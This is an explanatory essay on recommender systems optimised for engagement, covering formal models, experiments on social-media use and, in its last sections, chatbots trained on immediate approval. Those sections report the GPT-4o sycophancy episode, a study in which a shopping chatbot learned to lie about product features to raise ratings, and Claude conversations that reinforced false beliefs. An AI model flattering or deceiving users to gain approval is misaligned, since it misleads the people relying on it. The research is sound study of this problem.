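A video site makes too many choices for each viewer to ask about every one, so it relies on what viewers do. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) explains that developers still train recommenders to predict clicks, views and other engagement, and that these signals disproportionately reflect fast system 1 responses. Treating a longer session as a better one assumes that people stay because they are getting something out of it. Kleinberg and colleagues show how this assumption can fail even when a platform only wants to make its users happy.

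### A session in two phases

In their model, the user sees one item after another, such as posts or videos. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as system 2 wants more.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, which then takes the next item automatically, before system 2 can consider leaving. Kleinberg and colleagues call this *moreishness*.

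At first, system 2 wants to be there. This phase ends after each item with probability 1 − q, so it lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. Then system 2 has had enough. Further items are worth nothing to it and cost W each, but the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. There is a chance p of at least one unwanted item, p² of at least two, and so on, which adds up to an average of p/(1 − p). Over both phases,

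expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 knows what a visit is like on average, and if the expected utility is negative, the user stays away. With W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.5, the results are:

| Moreishness p | Expected length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 0 |
| above 2/3 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

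Suppose the platform tries slightly more moreish content and keeps every change that lengthens sessions. The average session doubles while the user's utility falls to zero, and the next change makes the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness (p) varies, session length always peaks where utility reaches zero, because more moreish content lengthens sessions until the user quits. The platform's data appear to show steady improvement until the user stops coming altogether (goes "cold turkey").

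The platform can't tell from the average session length how happy its users are. With v and W unchanged, p = 0 and q = 2/3 also give an average of 3 items, but the utility is 3 instead of 1. The full distribution of session lengths would separate those two cases, but it can't separate all cases, because swapping p and q leaves it unchanged. Content with p = 0.2 and q = 0.5 produces the same distribution as content with p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, but the utility is 1.75 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

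### When longer sessions are better sessions

Moreish content is often good content too. Suppose that value rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + 2p, with W = 1 and q = 0.5 as before. As p goes from 0 to 0.5, the average session grows from 2 items to 3, and utility rises from 2 to 3. Beyond that point, sessions get longer but utility falls, until the user quits at p = 0.84, where sessions average 7.4 items. A platform that increased p to maximise session length would raise utility at first and then reduce it to zero.

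If value rises by g for each unit of moreishness, the best p for the user is 1 − √(W(1 − q)/g). This optimum lies strictly between 0 and 1 only when g is greater than W(1 − q), which is 0.5 here. Kleinberg and colleagues state that it always lies in this range, but their own proof shows that the condition is needed. If g is smaller, any moreishness makes the user worse off.

They also prove that when the content with the longest sessions isn't the content with the highest utility, the content with the longest sessions must either be more moreish or hold system 2's interest for longer with less value per item. The second case can occur without inner conflict. For example, someone who wants to fix a tap might watch a short tutorial with v = 3 and q = 0.5, which gives a utility of 4 over an average of 2 videos. A padded series with v = 1.5 and q = 0.8 gives a utility of only 2.5 over an average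 of 5 videos. A platform that maximises session length will pick the series even when p = 0.

A platform can also fail users who have no inner conflict by not learning what they like. Suppose nine people in ten prefer popular videos, and the tenth prefers niche ones but will watch popular ones for just as long if nothing else is on offer. The platform loses no viewing time by showing everyone popular videos, so it has no reason to find out who prefers niche ones. If it included a few niche videos in each newcomer's first recommendations, people's choices would reveal their preferences, and most newcomers could skip the niche videos.

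Engagement is a good guide to value when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues show that users' losses are then limited. For example, if moreishness p is never above 0.1, value v is always within 0.05 of 2, and the best content would keep the user for 4 items, then maximising session length loses the user at most 0.63 out of a utility of about 4. They compare such content to the salad at the party rather than the crisps, but a platform that sees only session lengths can't tell which kind it has.

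### Finding out what kind of content it is

Survey responses are too scarce to guide every recommendation, but Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to check whether engagement is a reliable sign of value. A survey at the end of each session would distinguish the two platforms whose sessions average 3 items. Where p = 0 and q = 2/3, every extra item adds 1 to the user's utility, so people report being happier after longer sessions. Where p and q are both 0.5, users want only about half the items in a long session, so an extra item adds v/2 = 1 on average but also subtracts W = 1, and long sessions are no better than short ones. In general, utility eventually falls as sessions get longer if p is greater than q, and eventually rises if q is greater.

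A platform could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. On average, they see p/(1 − p) more items than they intended, so an average of one unwanted item per session implies that p = 0.5. The platform shouldn't try to eliminate these unwanted items, because in the example where v = 2 + 2p, the best content for the user causes one per session, and content that causes none is worth a third less.

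Counting users also helps, and it doesn't require asking them anything. People differ in what else they could be doing, and those with better alternatives leave first. Kleinberg and colleagues plot a case in which q = 0.5, v = 1 + 0.7p, and W is spread evenly across the population from 0.5 to 1. The table gives calculated values for some points on their curves, along with average utility.

| p | Share of people who visit | Items per visitor | Items per person, visitors or not | Average utility per person |
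|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.27 | 100% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | 92% | 2.7 | 2.5 | 0.56 |
| 0.60 | 62% | 3.5 | 2.2 | 0.34 |
| 0.80 | 4% | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.00 |

A platform that considers only the sessions of people who visit would keep raising p until hardly anyone visited. One that considers the total time of all users would stop at p = 0.40, which is still too high for users but harms them little. In this example, then, most of the harm comes from a badly chosen engagement measure.

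Design changes can also be informative. In the model, a break reminder is an item with little value and little appeal to system 1 that leaves system 2's appetite unchanged. Kleinberg and colleagues show that mixing kinds of content averages their values of p, q and v. For example, suppose again that W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.5, and that one item in ten is replaced with a break that takes as long as an item and has p = 0, v = 0 and q = 1.

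| Moreishness of the content | Length without and with breaks | Utility without and with breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 → 2.22 | 2 → 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 3 → 3.04 | 1 → 0.96 |
| 2/3 | 4 → 3.72 | 0 → 0.28 |

In these cases, breaks shorten sessions only when they also help the user, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that if people often leave right after a break, the content is probably moreish. Inferring the opposite when people stay is riskier, because a real recommender keeps learning while people take breaks. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a sleep reminder that increased late-night use on a large short-video platform. The paper attributes this to the interruption pushing the algorithm to explore, which led it to content that suited users better. A designer who expected breaks to shorten sessions of moreish content would have misread that result.

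Autoplay has the opposite effect to a break, since it gives system 2 fewer chances to step in. If a platform turns on autoplay and people watch much more celebrity gossip but only slightly more educational science, the gossip is probably more moreish. This inference depends on the designer being right about how autoplay changes p. Like Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, that belief has to come from outside the behavioural data.

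Showing more suggestions gives people more to choose from, but also more chances to be tempted. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of catching system 1, the chance that at least one does is 41% with five thumbnails and 88% with twenty. A platform that picks the number of thumbnails by measuring engagement will therefore tend to show more than its users want. Kleinberg and colleagues found exceptions. With more suggestions, a user who fears getting sucked in may demand more of each video and leave sooner, so the number that is best for the user can be higher than the number that maximises engagement.

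### What it takes for a user to retrain the recommender

In the models so far, the user can only accept the platform as it is or stay away. In practice, people also skip things hoping to see fewer of them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, by Ali Shirali, studies when this works. In its model, system 2 decides whether to accept a recommendation, and system 1 determines how long the person then stays. The recommender starts with an estimate of what kind of user it has, updates it after every acceptance or refusal, and shows whatever it predicts will bring the most engagement.

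In one of Shirali's examples, somebody opens a music app at work to hear calm music but is also a fan of singer X, whose songs are engaging and distracting. Suppose that X keeps this person listening for 10 songs and calm music for 4, while the reward to system 2 is 6 for a spell of X and 10 for calm music. If they always accept X, the recommender has no reason to offer anything else, even once it knows exactly who they are. The recommender does better by offering calm music only if they accept X less than 4/10 of the time. In general, the user has to accept the tempting item at a rate below L(b)/L(a), where L(a) and L(b) are the average times that the tempting item and the better item hold the user.

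Refusing means giving up a reward of 6 now. If one refusal is enough to identify the user, they receive nothing this time and 10 every time after that, instead of 6 every time. With a discount factor γ per recommendation, refusing is better when 10γ > 6. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many recommendations ahead the user takes into account:

1/(1 − γ) > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

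Here r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of the tempting item and the better one. The music listener needs a horizon above 2.5. A user who looks far enough ahead loses a fixed amount at the start and then gets what they want. One who doesn't will keep accepting X and lose 4 on every recommendation for as long as they use the app. If X were worth 9 instead of 6, the listener would need a horizon above 10.

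Some users don't have to do any of this, because enough other people want the same thing. The recommender offers the better item from the start when

λ × L(b) ≥ m

where λ is the share of users of this type and m measures how strongly everyone else's behaviour favours the tempting item. Suppose that the only other users are fans who want X and always refuse calm music. Then m is 10 times their share, and calm music is the default only if at least 71% of listeners want it. The burden of retraining a recommender therefore falls on people with minority tastes. Shirali notes that the two items could equally be popular and niche content.

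Shirali then adds a button that does nothing for the user except cost a small effort, c. Somebody who wants calm music can press it, and people who want X have no reason to. Since the button now tells the recommender what kind of user this is, the user no longer has to refuse X outright and can accept it just under 40% of the time. The required horizon becomes

[r(b) − (r(a) × L(b)/L(a) − c)] / (r(b) − r(a))

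With c = 0.4, the listener's required horizon falls by 20%, from 2.5 to 2. The proportional reduction is (r(a)/r(b)) × (L(b)/L(a)) − c/r(b).

Shirali calls the reduction substantial, but the formula implies that it is small for the worst temptations. If X held the listener ten times as long as calm music, the reduction would be less than 10% even if pressing the button took no effort. The recommender still maximises engagement, so even when the data show that the user prefers calm music, it keeps recommending X unless the user turns X down often enough to bring its expected engagement below that of calm music. A "not interested" button would do far more on a platform that treated a press as a reason in itself to change what it shows.

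### Estimating value from return visits and ratings

A platform that did want to serve system 2 would need a better signal than time spent. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose using people's return visits. A moreish session may bring somebody back within the hour, but they expect that effect to wear off quickly, while a session that was worth the time keeps bringing the person back for longer. They model the rate of visits at any moment as

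μ + Σ [n₁ρ₁ exp(−ρ₁s) + n₂ρ₂ exp(−ρ₂s)]

where μ is a base rate, the sum runs over past sessions, and s is the time since each one. n₁ and n₂ are the average numbers of extra visits that a session triggers through system 1 and system 2, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the speeds at which the two effects fade. With the values in their main experiment, ρ₁ = 4 and ρ₂ = 1, system 1's pull has dropped by 98% after one unit of time and system 2's by 63%. Visits after a long gap are therefore mostly evidence of value. Both n₁ and n₂ depend on how well the session's content matched the person's tastes, of which each person has two sets, one for each system. The method infers both and then ranks items by system 2's tastes alone.

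Agarwal and colleagues prove that both sets of tastes can be recovered from enough data if the two effects fade at different speeds. Peysakhovich's method needed a similar condition to separate temptations from goals. In Agarwal and colleagues' simulations, the errors in both sets of tastes were very large when the speeds were equal and fell sharply as the gap widened. Recommending by the inferred system 2 tastes achieved the highest possible utility. Recommending by the sum of both sets, their stand-in for engagement, achieved only about half as much when the two systems' tastes were even slightly opposed.

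The amount of data is a problem. The experiment on fading speeds used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all from one simulated user. Somebody who opened an app 20 times a day would need 140 years to produce that many sessions. The paper suggests pooling people who behave alike, which would help only if their inner conflicts are also alike. The proof also assumes that what the platform shows doesn't depend on when the user has visited before, but real recommenders constantly adjust to the user's history.

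Ratings also provide evidence of what people value. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) assume that people give more weight to an item's lasting value, which they call *enrichment*, when they rate it than when they choose it. Comparing a person's ratings with their choices then gives separate estimates of enrichment and temptation. This works even if temptation affects ratings, as long as it affects choices more.

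They also consider what the person would do if they didn't like the recommendations. Suppose people choose by adding a quarter of an item's enrichment to three quarters of its temptation, and the alternative is online gambling.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Serious documentary | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Cat video | 1 | 6 | 4.75 |

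If the platform recommends only the documentary, the person gambles and gets an enrichment of 0. If it recommends the science show, they watch it and get 5. If it also recommends the cat video, they watch that instead and get 1. Suppose the alternative to watching is revising for an exam rather than gambling, with an enrichment of 9, a temptation of 0 and so a score of 2.25. The platform should then recommend the documentary or nothing, because the person will revise.

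Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform that knows all of these quantities should recommend, in each round, the single item with the highest expected enrichment, taking into account the chance that the person does something else. In their simulations, this rule also beat recommenders based on clicks, ratings or enrichment alone when the platform had to estimate the quantities. They repeated the comparison with film ratings from MovieLens. Because MovieLens doesn't record which films people chose from which suggestions, they simulated the choices, and they assumed that the ratings reflect only enrichment. The rule again did best, but they had built this test with their own model.

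*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) keeps the engagement-maximising recommender and adds a second one that is rewarded when users turn content down and penalised for long sessions. This reduced addiction-like behaviour in simulated users, but in the first version many of them eventually left the platform. Training both recommenders on every interaction made moderate use more stable.

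### What the models take for granted

All of these models need some standard for what is good for the user, whether it is called utility, reward or enrichment. Kleinberg and colleagues and Shirali use system 2's preferences as that standard. Anwar and colleagues leave open what enrichment consists of, but ratings can identify it only if people base their ratings on it. Infante and colleagues' doubts about an inner rational agent therefore apply here too, though less to a platform that asks people how long they meant to stay.

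The prediction that users will quit before the platform makes them worse off depends on the foresight of system 2, which is sophisticated in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. If system 2 is instead naive, it expects to leave as soon as it has had enough. With W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.5, it expects a utility of 2 from every visit, whatever p is. At p = 0.9 it gets −7 over an average of 11 items, yet it comes back the next day. Since no user quits, a platform could not detect the harm by counting users.

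Shirali's model also requires users to have foresight and to know how rewarding each kind of item is before they decide what to refuse. It assumes that the recommender knows how each type of user behaves. It leaves out content creators, who might respond to a change in what the recommender promotes.

The models of Kleinberg and colleagues, Shirali and Agarwal and colleagues also assume that people's tastes are fixed. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore distinguish moreishness from addiction, in which past use of a product changes how much a person will enjoy it and how they feel without it. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't cover long-term addictive use. Somebody with a strong habit may return every day for years to a platform that doesn't benefit them, and a method based on return visits would count each visit as evidence of value.

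## Evidence from people using social media and chatbots

The models of recommenders show how people could choose things in the moment that they don't endorse later, but mostly with invented users. To measure this gap in real people, a researcher has to observe both what people choose in the moment and what the same people endorse, for example by letting them set a limit one day and recording what they do the next.

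The cause of the gap matters as much as its size. Present bias can cause it, as when somebody knows that another video will leave them short of sleep and watches it anyway. So can ignorance of the consequences, as when somebody buys a television because a chatbot wrongly told them that it had the feature they needed. A platform that earns money from attention can widen the gap, because it has reason to exploit both weaknesses or to leave out things that people would have valued more but looked at for less time. An experiment with screen-time limits comes close to isolating the effect of poor self-control, and one with a shopping chatbot isolates the effect of ignorance, but most other studies measure a gap without showing what caused it.

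### Limits that people set on their own phones

For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram adverts in spring 2020. Participants installed an Android app that recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A random 60% of them could also use it to set a daily time limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, but most people who reached their limit could still get extra time that day, either at once or after a wait of 2 to 20 minutes. A random fifth of the people who could set limits didn't have this option.

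Nobody received money for setting a limit, but 78% of this group set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits until the final weeks. The group's use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the limit feature for three weeks.

Choosing to limit one's own use is better evidence of present bias than a single change of plan, as in Read and van Leeuwen's snack study, because time-consistent people have little reason to restrict themselves. Allcott and colleagues also answer the worry that people sign up for commitments by mistake. Their participants kept choosing limits for twelve weeks, and those who used the limits more also tended to report more addictive behaviour and a stronger wish to cut down.

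People's ignorance of their own habits explains little of the result. The comparison group had the same app and could see its own screen time, so seeing those figures doesn't explain the 22-minute difference. When asked to predict their use over the next three weeks, people in that group underestimated it by only 6 minutes a day, or about 4%. That supports Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption that users foresee their own lapses, although participants had just received a reminder of their recent use, which platforms don't normally give.

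The experiment doesn't isolate present bias perfectly. The app warned people five minutes and one minute before a limit, which would also help somebody who loses track of time. A fifth of the group could extend their time immediately, so for them a limit was closer to a reminder. Because everybody used the same social media apps, the experiment can't show how much of the temptation came from the apps' design.

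### From 22 minutes to a third of all use

A second treatment tested whether use is habit-forming. For three weeks, a random quarter of the participants earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

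Allcott and colleagues combine the two treatments in a model that resembles Peysakhovich's. If u(x; s) is the value of spending x minutes on the apps given a stock of habit s, people judge their use differently at different times:

in advance: u(x; s)

in the moment: u(x; s) + γx

The extra γx is temptation, which affects what people do but doesn't count as a benefit. The stock of habit grows with use and fades at a rate set by ρ:

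s′ = ρ(s + x)

The model predicts that without temptation people would eventually use the apps 48 minutes a day less, which is 31% of their use. This is more than double the effect of the limits because habit adds to it. As a rough illustration, suppose that each lasting extra minute creates enough habit to add another 0.54 minutes. The 22 minutes then add 12 more, those add about 6, and the total approaches 22/(1 − 0.54) = 48. (The 0.54 is worked backwards from the two published figures.)

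The 31% therefore depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds, while the 22 minutes come directly from the experiment. Allcott and colleagues assume that the limits removed all self-control problems, which makes their estimate conservative. Other features of the study could have inflated it. Their surveys led people through setting limits to match their ideal use, and they suspect that merely offering the feature would have had a smaller effect. The study also ran among volunteers during the first months of the pandemic, though weighting the sample to look more like the country raised the estimate.

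The bonus also revealed that participants understood how habits worked but mostly failed to act on it, a mistake distinct from both ignorance and present bias. They heard about the bonus three weeks ahead and correctly predicted that its effects would last. Somebody who took habit fully into account would have started cutting down early to make the paid weeks easier, but participants made only 12% of the adjustment that the model predicts for such a person.

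### How much people differ

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief about the same experiment, shows that the average is a poor guide to any one person. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 for 13%. Before the experiment, about 42% said they didn't want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth.

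Since 42% of the sample said they wanted no change and 78% of the limit group set binding limits, at least a fifth of that group must have done both if it resembled the whole sample. Perhaps they were content with their total phone use but wanted less of one app, or perhaps they followed the survey's suggestion. Either way, an assistant that took a limit as proof that someone wanted to cut down overall would sometimes be wrong. Asking people whether they want to cut down is still worthwhile, because, by participants' own reports, both treatments did more good for those who had said beforehand that they did.

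People who overuse something may still be glad to have it. Allcott and colleagues estimated the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American users. Estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users run from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. Present bias seems to distort people's choice of how long to use social media much more than their choice to use it at all. Using less also brought only modest gains. The paid group's overall well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly through better concentration, and the limit group's smaller rise was not statistically significant.

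### What people say about their own feeds

Time limits show how much time people want to spend on social media, but not which posts they want to see. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked 806 American Twitter users about individual tweets in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read both sets, mixed together, and said for each tweet whether they wanted to see others like it.

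Overall, users rated the tweets picked by the algorithm slightly higher than the latest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. Both gaps are small. If ratings followed a bell curve, a political tweet picked by the algorithm would be rated below one from the chronological feed about 55% of the time. Internal tests at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the site when tweets are ranked by engagement than when they appear in time order. By users' own account, the extra time seems to have added very little value, which is the pattern that Kleinberg and colleagues warn about in their session-length model.

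The algorithm's tweets were angrier, and they left readers feeling worse about the other political side. Milli and colleagues therefore tried a third feed, made of the ten tweets that each person had rated highest out of about twenty. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. People may therefore still prefer their own side after reflection, so it would be wrong to treat that preference as mere impulse.

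The test of the third feed was exploratory, and it drew on a small pool of tweets, half of them already chosen by engagement. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. A more basic weakness is that people judged each tweet right after reading it. Their answers were more deliberate than clicks, but they may differ from what people would have said the next day.

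More deliberation may widen the gap between stated and revealed preferences. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reports a study of Americans aged 18 to 24 who arranged news feeds for themselves. Their feeds resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than a random ordering did. Participants didn't exclude opposing political views, and they said they wanted politically diverse ones. But people arranging a feed for a researcher may choose what they think will look good.

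A feed can show people posts that clash with their values even when those people have no present bias. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* proposes that this happens on X, formerly Twitter, because Democrats often reply to such posts to argue with them, and the algorithm counts the replies as interest and shows them more. People who reply this way may endorse doing so, both at the time and later. The error is in how the algorithm interprets their replies. The researchers say this explanation still needs a causal test.

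### Recommending what people would ideally read

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, asked 898 people how much they would *actually* want to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would *ideally* want to. They trained one recommender on each set of answers. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants each got an article chosen by one of the two recommenders or at random. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two recommenders would have picked different articles.

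| | Article picked for actual preferences | Article picked for ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The recommender for ideal preferences was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the other was more likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal. People enjoyed the scandal more but felt that the tips did them more good. As with the dieter, which recommender served them better depends on whether we judge by enjoyment or by benefit. The two kinds of preference also had a lot in common, and both recommenders did better than a random article on every measure.

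Ignorance can't explain much of this gap, because people in the first stage distinguished what they would read from what they ideally would read before reading anything. But the questions put "actually" and "ideally" in capitals, which encourages people to look for a difference. Each participant read only one article, whether or not they had chosen it. Feeling better off a minute after reading about pensions also doesn't show that someone is better off.

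### When platforms rank by survey answers

Khambatta and colleagues' 12-point drop in clicks suggests that a platform would have to give up engagement to serve people's ideals, but companies that have added survey answers to their rankings report that engagement rose. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a system that asks some viewers of Facebook's short videos to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests, then trains a model to predict everyone else's ratings. Meta's older rules for guessing interests had been right about only 48% of the videos they flagged. In a test with over 10 million users, the new model raised high ratings by 5.4%, cut low ratings by 6.8% and raised total engagement by 5.2%.

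*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports similar results from a seven-day test on another short-video platform, where training the recommender on satisfaction questionnaires improved questionnaire scores and increased watch time and time in the app.

In these cases, momentary and stated preferences agreed, most likely because the platforms didn't know their users' tastes well and learned them from the surveys. Someone who loves woodworking clips wants to see them both in the moment and on reflection, so a recommender that discovers this serves both preferences. But a question about interests asked mid-session would miss the conflict that Allcott and colleagues measured, because a viewer can truthfully answer that the fortieth video matches their interests and still wish they had stopped at the tenth.

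Published successes also give a one-sided picture, because companies choose which changes to launch and which to write about. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), platforms reward their product teams for short-term gains in use. A ranking that made people happier but led them to spend less time on the platform would have been harder to launch, and probably harder to publish.

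Some changes do reduce use. *Bonsai* (2025) cites tests that Meta ran in 2020, in which feeds closer to time order cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Users may have wanted some of what they stopped viewing, since these feeds didn't follow anybody's stated preferences, and the Twitter users in Milli and colleagues' study rated tweets in time order slightly lower overall.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension, working from outside the companies, to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X on their computers for six months around the 2024 American election. Five rankings promoted content meant to reduce political hostility, such as news or posts that both parties might like. On average, these rankings reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, and increased time on X by 0.32.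 So X's own ranking wasn't maximizing the time these people spent there, and a company's incentives can't fully explain what it shows its users.

The rankings slightly reduced hostility between the parties, but people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of that decline came from two rankings, one that added news and one that showed posts contradicting political stereotypes. The researchers, not the users, had chosen what to promote. A feed can be better for society by a researcher's standard even if its readers like it less. An assistant would have the same problem if its designers rejected engagement in favour of their own idea of a healthy feed.

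### Letting people describe the feed they want

Another way to learn stated preferences is to let people put them in words. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested personal feeds built from interviews about what each participant wanted to see. Of the participants, 48% preferred their new feed to a baseline feed, 29% preferred the baseline and 23% had no preference. When participants instead stated their wishes through a structured manual process, the result was close to a tie, with 33% preferring the new feed and 28% the baseline.

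The interviews helped, but three in ten people still preferred the feed made without asking them anything. Some people may describe their wants badly, or want things they never think to mention. The interview also worked much better than the manual version, which suggests that a poor way of asking can hide a real preference.

The accounts people follow can also be a poor guide to what they want, because people often follow them without really choosing to. Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026), in *Frictions in News Consumption*, ran a five-week field experiment with more than 3,000 American Facebook users and found that people build up the set of news sources they follow quite passively. If somebody follows a low-quality news page only because it turned up years ago and they never removed it, the page reflects neither temptation nor a considered preference. A recommender that infers their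 tastes from the pages they follow will show them more pages like it.

### A chatbot trained to please

Chatbot developers have relied heavily on *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare a chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the developers train the chatbot to produce answers that it scores highly. The developers are therefore inferring what people want from choices made in the moment, because people rate an answer before they have acted on it. A known side effect of RLHF is *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy.

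In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update came to be released. OpenAI had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the release, the standard tests looked good and a small group of users seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released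 it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI checked the model using the same kind of momentary approval it had used in training. A tester who compared the model with their own idea of a good adviser noticed a problem that didn't show up in users' ratings. OpenAI has since said that it will let such concerns block a release even when user tests look good.

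The episode is weak evidence about causes because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used new data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI also calls its own explanation an early assessment, and it doesn't say whether the people who liked the update would have changed their minds. Some may have believed the flattery, which is ignorance, while others may have recognized it as flattery and enjoyed it anyway, which is closer to temptation.

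### Rating the advice before and after it fails

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) isolates ignorance by using a setting without temptation. A customer has a fixed requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses between three products whose features only the chatbot can see. The customer's *true utility* is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement. For a product that meets it, the utility is the price of the cheapest product that meets it divided by the price paid. Someone who pays $500 when a $400 television would have met the requirement gets 0.8.

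The researchers trained one version of a chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation, as in RLHF, and another on *hindsight* ratings, given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. A separate language model simulated both the customer and the world, and the chatbot's claims did not influence the outcomes it produced. A chatbot can raise an immediate rating by making a television sound better than it is, but it can't change a simulated outcome that way.

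As a chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When none of the televisions had 8K, the version trained on hindsight feedback said so.

Liang and colleagues then tested both versions on 200 people. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and they could return the purchase.

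| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that saw only the first row couldn't have told the two chatbots apart, even though customers of one would have been better off buying nothing. Present bias can't explain the drop from 3.74 to 2.65, because the requirement was the same before and after, and a profit motive can't explain it either, because the researchers had nothing to sell. The chatbot did harm because of the signal it learned from, as did the host who refills the crisps.

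The same isolation limits how far the result extends. Participants shopped to meet somebody else's requirement in ten invented scenarios and learned the outcome within minutes. In real life, people may not find out for years that advice about a job or a marriage was wrong, and a simulated outcome is only as accurate as the model that produces it. The effect on sycophancy was small. On a benchmark where lower scores mean less sycophancy, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the one trained on hindsight 0.667.

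Hindsight ratings could also help with temptation, because people give them when the tempting option is out of reach. This could matter even when seeing the outcome gives them no new information, as with a dieter who already knows what a donut does to the diet. If a chatbot trained on such ratings gave dieters better advice, that result alone wouldn't show whether the improvement came from the extra information or from the later timing of the ratings.

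### Approval and regret in conversations with Claude

The closest thing to field evidence on chatbots is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude using automated tools that keep the text private. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. They call this *disempowerment potential*.

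Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though all kinds were more frequent when people talked about relationships or their health. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' stories of persecution. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages and told users when to send them, and the users seemed to send them unchanged.

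In a separate set of chats that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more thumbs-up than average, whichever of the three risks was involved. Sharma and colleagues also found people who had sent messages that Claude drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred disempowering ones, so training a chatbot to score well with that model wouldn't reliably remove the problem.

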